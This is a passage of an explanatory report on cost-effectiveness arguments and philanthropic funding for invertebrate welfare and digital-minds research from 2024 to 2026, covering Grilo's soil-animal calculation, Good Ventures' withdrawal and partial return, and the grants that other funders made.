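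Grilo compares averaging models that disagree to averaging the answers of seven-year-olds asked how gravity weakens with distance. The right exponent is -2. If 60% of the children choose it, 20% choose -20 and 20% choose -200, the average is -45.2, which is absurd. The proper conclusion is that the children don't know. Grilo thinks that when models disagree this much, more research should come before action. Shiller defended averaging for the consciousness model, arguing that experts disagree fundamentally and that a shared estimate is useful even if everyone finds it flawed.

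### Soil animals against computer hardware

Despite these doubts, in September 2025 Grilo published a calculation comparing money spent on digital welfare with money spent on soil animals. The calculation covers some insects (ants and termites), but also springtails, mites and nematodes. It does not directly address farmed insects.

The digital side of the calculation has three steps:

1. A human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, or 3.16 × 10^22 a year.
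2. A year of fully healthy human life is worth one quality-adjusted life year (QALY), so each operation is worth 3.17 × 10^-23 QALY. Grilo assumes that a computer produces the same welfare per operation.
3. The best-value hardware on 9 November 2023 performed 4.2 × 10^18 operations per dollar, so a dollar buys 0.000133 QALY. At that rate, the equivalent of one healthy human year costs about $7,500.

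The money for soil animals goes to a fund that prevents human deaths. The people who survive need food grown on farmland, which Grilo assumed has fewer soil animals than the land it replaces. Grilo also guessed that these animals have bad lives, so fewer of them would be better, and estimated that each dollar prevents 5.07 billion animal-years in the soil. If all of these were nematode-years, nematodes had a welfare range of 0.00006, and their lives were a quarter as bad as a fully happy nematode's life is good, the gain would be about 75,000 QALYs per dollar. Grilo's more detailed figure is close to that, and is 530 million times the figure for digital welfare.

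Closing a gap of that size would take 29 doublings in how many operations a dollar buys. At the recent rate of one doubling every 2.1 years, that would take about 61 years, until 2084. Grilo expected it to take longer, because chips may approach physical limits after only six to ten more doublings.

The gap is so large partly because Grilo compared the fund with buying hardware to run a happy digital mind. That is like helping people by paying for their food, which few charities would consider the best they could do. Even if soil animals count for nothing, the fund's benefits to humans are enough for it to beat the hardware by a factor of about 1,100. Grilo accepted that there are probably better ways to raise digital welfare, but added that the fund is probably not the best way to help soil animals either.

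Lucius Caviola, a researcher on digital minds, asked whether digital systems could produce welfare much more efficiently than humans. Grilo guessed that current systems are less efficient, since they may not be sentient, but knew of no principled way to estimate it. However, the formula used in the calculation suggests a higher efficiency. With an exponent of 0.5, a nematode has about 17,000 times as much welfare range per neuron as a human. Grilo applies this advantage to small animals but uses the human rate for computers. If the hardware ran many nematode-sized minds, and each needed computing power in proportion to its neurons, the same rule would reduce the gap from 530 million to about 31,000, which would take 15 doublings, or about 31 years, to close.

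Caviola also asked about norms or policies that could prevent large-scale digital suffering decades from now. Grilo replied that the world would be so different after 29 doublings that trying to influence it today would be like having tried, 61 years ago, to influence digital welfare now. But 61 years is how long buying hardware would take to become competitive. A policy could become competitive sooner, because it affects computers that other people have paid for. Suppose a $1 million campaign raised the welfare of digital minds on $1 trillion of hardware by a tenth. Each dollar would then do as much as $100,000 spent on hardware. With the small-minds adjustment as well, spending on digital welfare would be about three times as effective as the alternative. The campaign is hypothetical and its success is assumed, but the example shows that a 530-million-fold advantage can easily disappear.

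By December 2025, Grilo had become very uncertain whether soil animals have good or bad lives, and whether more farmland reduces their numbers. According to the original post, if their lives are good, donors can instead support a project that reduces farmland, and one such project would be about half as cost-effective. Switching projects doesn't resolve the uncertainty about farmland's effect on their numbers, because both projects affect soil animals by changing the amount of farmland.

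Birnbaum objected that if bad lives are only slightly more likely than good ones, a project to reduce numbers is almost as likely to do harm as good. Grilo replied that expected value depends only on average welfare. In Grilo's example, the average life is a quarter as bad as a fully happy one is good, but the uncertainty is so wide that the chance of a bad life is only 50.9%. (Grilo's percentiles imply about 53%, which doesn't affect the argument.) The expected benefit of reducing numbers is the same as if welfare were certain to equal that average. Even so, Grilo now recommends prioritizing research on how to help soil animals over changing land use.

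### Acting on tiny probabilities

Some critics object to deciding such cases by an average, because they think a remote possibility shouldn't determine how a budget is spent just because somebody has attached a large enough number to it. With an exponent of 0.188, for example, the nematode version of Grilo's calculation gives about 33 million QALYs per dollar. A donor who uses the average and thinks there is only a one-in-a-million chance that this is right must still count 33 QALYs per dollar, over 200 times what the fund achieves for humans. The same objection applies to the largest estimates of how many digital minds the future could contain.

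The usual reply is that any cut-off is arbitrary and that ignoring small risks can be disastrous, but this works less well for sentience. If 10,000 factories each dismiss a one-in-10,000 chance of a fatal accident, somebody will probably die, because the factories' risks are largely independent. The doubt about nematodes, like the doubt about insects, is mostly about whether the whole group is sentient. If 10,000 donors each act on the same one-in-10,000 chance that a group is sentient, most likely none of them will have achieved anything.

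Many of the probabilities in this debate aren't tiny. Few people would ignore a 4.5% chance of a house fire. Someone who disregarded every chance below one in a thousand would still have reason to consider the welfare of language models, and probably that of farmed insects. The cut-off matters much more for nematodes and for futures that depend on a long chain of unlikely events.

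## What funders did from 2024 to 2026

On 14 June 2024, about two weeks before the AI Welfare Debate Week, Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes". Together they made up less than 5% of its yearly giving and less than 10% of any one field it supported. It also said that by default it wouldn't expand into new causes in the near term. Each new area had taken up a lot of its leaders' time and energy, and they wanted to focus on fewer strategies they believed in more strongly.

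Good Ventures said this was its own decision, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, who recommend grants to it. It thought it was very likely passing up valuable work and hoped other donors would fund some of it.

### What Good Ventures dropped

The announcement did not name the areas, but Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, gave one example the same day in *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024). He said that staff had been interested in exploring research on whether digital minds might matter morally, as a potential new focus area, and that Good Ventures did not plan to fund it. He asked interested donors to get in touch.

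Open Philanthropy had funded a little of this research before. Longterm Wiki's *Mila — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* records a grant of $237,931 to Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, for a project on AI consciousness and moral status, and its *Université de Montréal — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* records another $210,552 for the university's part in the project. But Open Philanthropy had not yet built a programme, so the 2024 decision mostly prevented one from starting.

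Good Ventures was ending support that invertebrate charities already relied on. Berger's post mentioned only digital minds, but a commenter listed the areas being dropped as wild animal welfare, all invertebrate welfare (including farmed shrimp), digital minds and gene editing. Grantees later confirmed the animal areas. Rethink Priorities said that Good Ventures had stopped funding work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals, and that this funding had supported much of its work over the previous 18 months. Another reader asked how new donors would learn from Berger's post that invertebrate groups needed money.

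According to one reply in the same thread, the farm animal budget wasn't shrinking, so any money cut from invertebrate work would go to other farmed animals. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* fits that account. Its summary of the year's farm animal work covers hens, broiler chickens, wild-caught fish and alternative proteins, and its headline result is 141 new cage-free commitments from companies.

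### Moskovitz's reasons

Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation Good Ventures is, answered questions at length under Berger's post and gave different reasons for the two causes.

He doubted that insects should be a priority, since the money could have gone to chickens, cows or pigs. He had thought about the choice for a long time and wrote, "I think I could be convinced, but I haven't been yet." The sums were small but kept growing, as did the number of similar small areas within farm animal welfare. He wanted somebody who felt strongly about insects to take over.

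He didn't express that kind of doubt about digital minds, which he placed "within the circle of moral concern", and he knew the work was still inexpensive. But he had two reasons for leaving it to another funder. AI safety already kept him "more than fully occupied", and he thought that work on digital minds encourages the idea that the danger comes from machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. He hoped for a funder who would pay for the research and also help explain it to the public.

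The *Terminator* remark comes from a comment that Moskovitz partly took back. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, had guessed that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He suspected that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna didn't think the dropped work was valuable, and that they wanted to avoid damage to their reputations or other problems from backing "weird" projects. Moskovitz answered that he considered all the dropped work valuable in expectation. He called the point about reputation and other problems "basically right", but said that these problems affected the whole movement, not just the two of them.

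Many readers took this as an admission that public relations explained the cuts. Moskovitz then added a note saying that they had misunderstood what he was affirming and that he was taking it back. Elsewhere in the thread, he said he had meant a wider set of concerns, including stress, energy and political influence, and asked people to quote him instead of paraphrasing. Reputation therefore seems to have been one consideration among several, and it had little to do with the reason he gave for cutting insect funding.

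Habryka replied that he would be very surprised if digital minds, "of all things", damaged anyone's reputation. He thought that a movement trying to control AI systems without asking whether they have moral value had "pretty seriously lost its path". He also argued that unusual research had attracted other large donors, including Jed McCaleb, and that dropping it would reduce the movement's total support. Habryka had a stake in the argument because the same change had cut off Lightcone's funding from Good Ventures.

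The evidence about reputation was thin on both sides. One commenter observed that nearly all of the past year's bad press about effective altruism had concerned areas that Good Ventures was keeping. But almost nobody outside the movement had heard of AI welfare at the time, so this is weak evidence about what would happen if the field grew. Another commenter, whose friends, even highly educated ones, thought the spending strange, could easily imagine a hostile article about millions spent on the welfare of robots that don't exist yet.

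### Who paid for invertebrates

The Arthropoda Foundation launched on the day of the withdrawal. In *Help Fund Insect Welfare Science*, Fischer, Waldhorn and abrahamrowe (2024) said that new academic labs were ready to run important studies but that the funding was "now uncertain", without mentioning Good Ventures. They wanted a fund that could commit money several years ahead, because a scientist who agrees today to take on a graduate student next year may not see the finished project for three years.

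Fischer thought at the time that the foundation could easily give away about $100,000 a year, and in 2025 it granted about $160,000. When a user asked why it wouldn't also pay for campaigns to restrict insect farming, Fischer answered that empirical research was especially hard to fund and essential to improving industry practice. Abraham Rowe, another founder, thought roughly none of the movement's resources should go to nematodes, almost the opposite of Grilo's priorities.

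The Navigation Fund, McCaleb's foundation, mounted a larger rescue in its first year of making grants. It made a non-binding commitment to keep all the regular grantees that Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme could no longer support funded through 2026. This included Rethink Priorities' insect work, but not all of its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals. At least in the short run, McCaleb gave more because of the cuts, though he was one of the donors Habryka expected them to put off.

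The fund didn't publish a list of the charities. One commenter understood that at least one charity considered being named a public relations risk, so Good Ventures wasn't the only organization worried about appearances.

The commitment preserved existing work but didn't replace the growth that grantees had hoped for. Wild Animal Initiative, which supports research on the welfare of wild animals, had been receiving $2 million a year from Open Philanthropy, about half its budget. The Navigation Fund planned to continue at the same rate for six months after that grant ended. The charity still thought it would probably cut its spending by about 40%, mainly by giving less to university researchers.

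The EA Animal Welfare Fund, which pools money from many donors, also supports invertebrate work. EA Funds' *July to December 2025* (2026) reports $2.48 million in approved grants for work on all animals, including some grants that partner organisations pay for. The table lists the relevant grants alongside those from the other two funders.

| Funder | Recipient or purpose | Amount | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
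| Arthropoda Foundation | Seven insect studies | About $160,000 | Granted in 2025 |
| EA Animal Welfare Fund | Rethink Priorities' work on insects, shrimp and wild animals | $214,678 | One year |
| EA Animal Welfare Fund | Crustacean Compassion, a British charity | $137,000 | Two years |
| A partner of the EA Animal Welfare Fund | Shrimp campaigns by the International Council for Animal Welfare | $148,000 | 2026 |
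| Navigation Fund | Wild Animal Initiative | About $1 million | July to December 2026 |
| Navigation Fund | New York University's wild animal programme | About $200,000 a year | About 18 months |

Adding up the rows doesn't give a yearly total for invertebrates, because they cover different periods and the two largest commitments are for wild animals in general. Rethink Priorities also has an invertebrate spending budget of $915,000, but some of that money comes from the funders in the table, so adding it to their grants would count that portion twice.

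Only the Arthropoda money is for insects alone. Shrimp and crabs are easier to campaign for, partly because British law already recognises them as sentient. According to EA Funds, Crustacean Compassion's published ratings cover the companies behind 90% of the decapods (crabs, lobsters, prawns and their relatives) sold by British retailers. None of these companies had a welfare policy before, and more than two-thirds now do. No one can yet show as much progress for insects, but EA Funds is reporting on a group it funds, and the written policies may not change how lobsters are killed.

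Small donors seem to like this cause too. In the EA Forum's Donation Elections, users vote on which charities should share a pot of donated money. The Shrimp Welfare Project, which works with producers to improve the lives and deaths of farmed shrimp, was among the winners in 2024, when 485 people voted, and in 2025, when 314 did. A charity for invertebrates can therefore beat better-known causes among Forum users. But users vote for organisations rather than causes, so some may have chosen the project for its practical method and good record without having a strong view on invertebrates.

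### Who paid for digital minds

On 28 May 2025, Zach Freitas-Groff announced the Digital Sentience Consortium, which offered funding for work on digital minds, in *Digital sentience funding opportunities* (zdgroff, 2025). Good Ventures had declined to enter the field almost a year earlier. Freitas-Groff is a grantmaker at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and ran the Consortium with two funders, the Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. *Digital Minds in 2025* described the Consortium's offer as the first large-scale funding call specifically for AI consciousness, sentience and moral status.

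Applicants had until 9 July to ask for a research fellowship, career-change support, or a grant for applied work such as starting an organisation. Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience* offered salaries of $55,000 to $100,000 a year through a university, or stipends of $80,000 to $125,000 paid directly. Freitas-Groff planned to try many approaches and see which worked, since the field had only a few dozen full-time workers and no established way of training more.

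The amount the Consortium awarded is not public. Longview Philanthropy gave no total budget in the announcement, and its Digital Sentience Fund is a private fund for donors who give more than $100,000. Longview sends the fund's reports directly to those donors, which it says allows it to back riskier or confidential projects. It directed over $50 million in 2025 across all its work, but most of its projects concern catastrophic risks, so this total does not show how much went to digital minds.

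Granted AI's *Digital Sentience Fund*, a grant directory's copy of a Longview appeal, reports about $2.5 million in proposals from the Consortium's round that Longview had vetted but that still needed a funder. This suggests that the field had room for at least $2.5 million more than it got, though it doesn't prove that the field could have absorbed $10 million by the end of 2025, which one Forum user had doubted. Longview was appealing to donors at the time, so it may have been generous in judging which projects were worth funding.

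Longview also calls the shortage of people the field's main bottleneck. The field can be short of people and still have unfunded proposals, because many of the opportunities on Longview's list were for training researchers or helping them change careers.

The Navigation Fund has since transferred its work on digital minds to the Astera Institute, which McCaleb also founded. Astera plans to spend more than $600 million over ten years on neuroscience, including research on how the brain produces conscious experience. That is a very large sum by the standards of either cause, and the findings could help people judge whether insects and machines are conscious. But the money is for studying brains, so it should not be counted as spending on AI welfare.

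In 2026 Longview Philanthropy opened a second round of digital minds funding, with applications closing on 24 July. Its *Request for Proposals* gives $50,000 to $2 million as the typical range for project grants and up to $150,000 a year for research fellowships, but does not state how many projects Longview would fund. In *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview*, Freitas-Groff (zdgroff, 2026) wanted more work on what would make an experience good or bad for an AI system, a question that had received much less attention than consciousness. Freitas-Groff was also more interested than before in how society should respond, and newly interested in religious traditions.

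Some people who care about digital minds doubt that this is the right way to spend the money. One commenter felt "only barely positive" about Longview's fund, expecting a mixture of research on consciousness and unfocused recruitment. The commenter wanted people to start from the distant future, when self-copying spacecraft might fill the universe with minds of some kind, and work backwards to what would improve that outcome. Freitas-Groff replied that the goal was to make the long-term future go well, and that broad research and field-building were among the best ways to do so. Another participant agreed, arguing that society will decide through politics which minds to create, so a community with good research and a good reputation has to exist beforehand. The first commenter still expected most recruits to go on studying present-day systems, which nobody can check until the fellows have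 been at work for a few years.

### Good Ventures returns to one of the two

According to a 1 October 2025 update in the comments under Berger's original post, Good Ventures was now open to supporting work on digital minds that Open Philanthropy recommended. Open Philanthropy was still deciding where the work would fit and whether to invite applications. Good Ventures would also consider more right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas, case by case. The update played down the change because Open Philanthropy was by then working with many other donors.

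It gave no reason for the reversal. One plausible explanation is that Moskovitz had got part of what he asked for. By October, other funders were helping to pay for the work and explain it publicly, and AI companies had begun to discuss the subject, so Good Ventures would no longer be the only large organization publicly associated with it.

The update listed several areas that Good Ventures would now consider but did not mention invertebrates, so the exclusion most likely still stood. Moskovitz had wanted someone else to take over insect funding because he thought chickens, cows and pigs were probably a better use of his money, and the arrival of other funders does not change that comparison.

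Open Philanthropy, soon renamed Coefficient Giving, can also direct money from other donors. In 2024, about 15% of the funds it raised or directed came from donors other than Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* puts these donors' contribution for 2025 at over $200 million, more than double the previous year's. Its public grants database has generally left out their grants, so finding none there for insects or digital minds doesn't show that Coefficient has directed no money to them. Good Ventures' willingness to consider grants for digital minds came with no budget.

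Without a total for digital minds, nobody can calculate the ratio of funding between the two causes in any year, but individual awards give some idea of the difference in scale. One Longview research fellow at the top of the 2026 range costs $150,000 a year, nearly as much as all seven studies the Arthropoda Foundation funded in 2025 combined.

Invertebrate groups also have less certainty about their funding for 2027. The Navigation Fund's existing commitment ends in December 2026, and the fund planned to decide late that year whether to support Open Philanthropy's former grantees through 2027. When the fund made the original promise, Wild Animal Initiative thought its own grant was more likely than not to be extended through 2027, but less likely than not to be extended through 2028.
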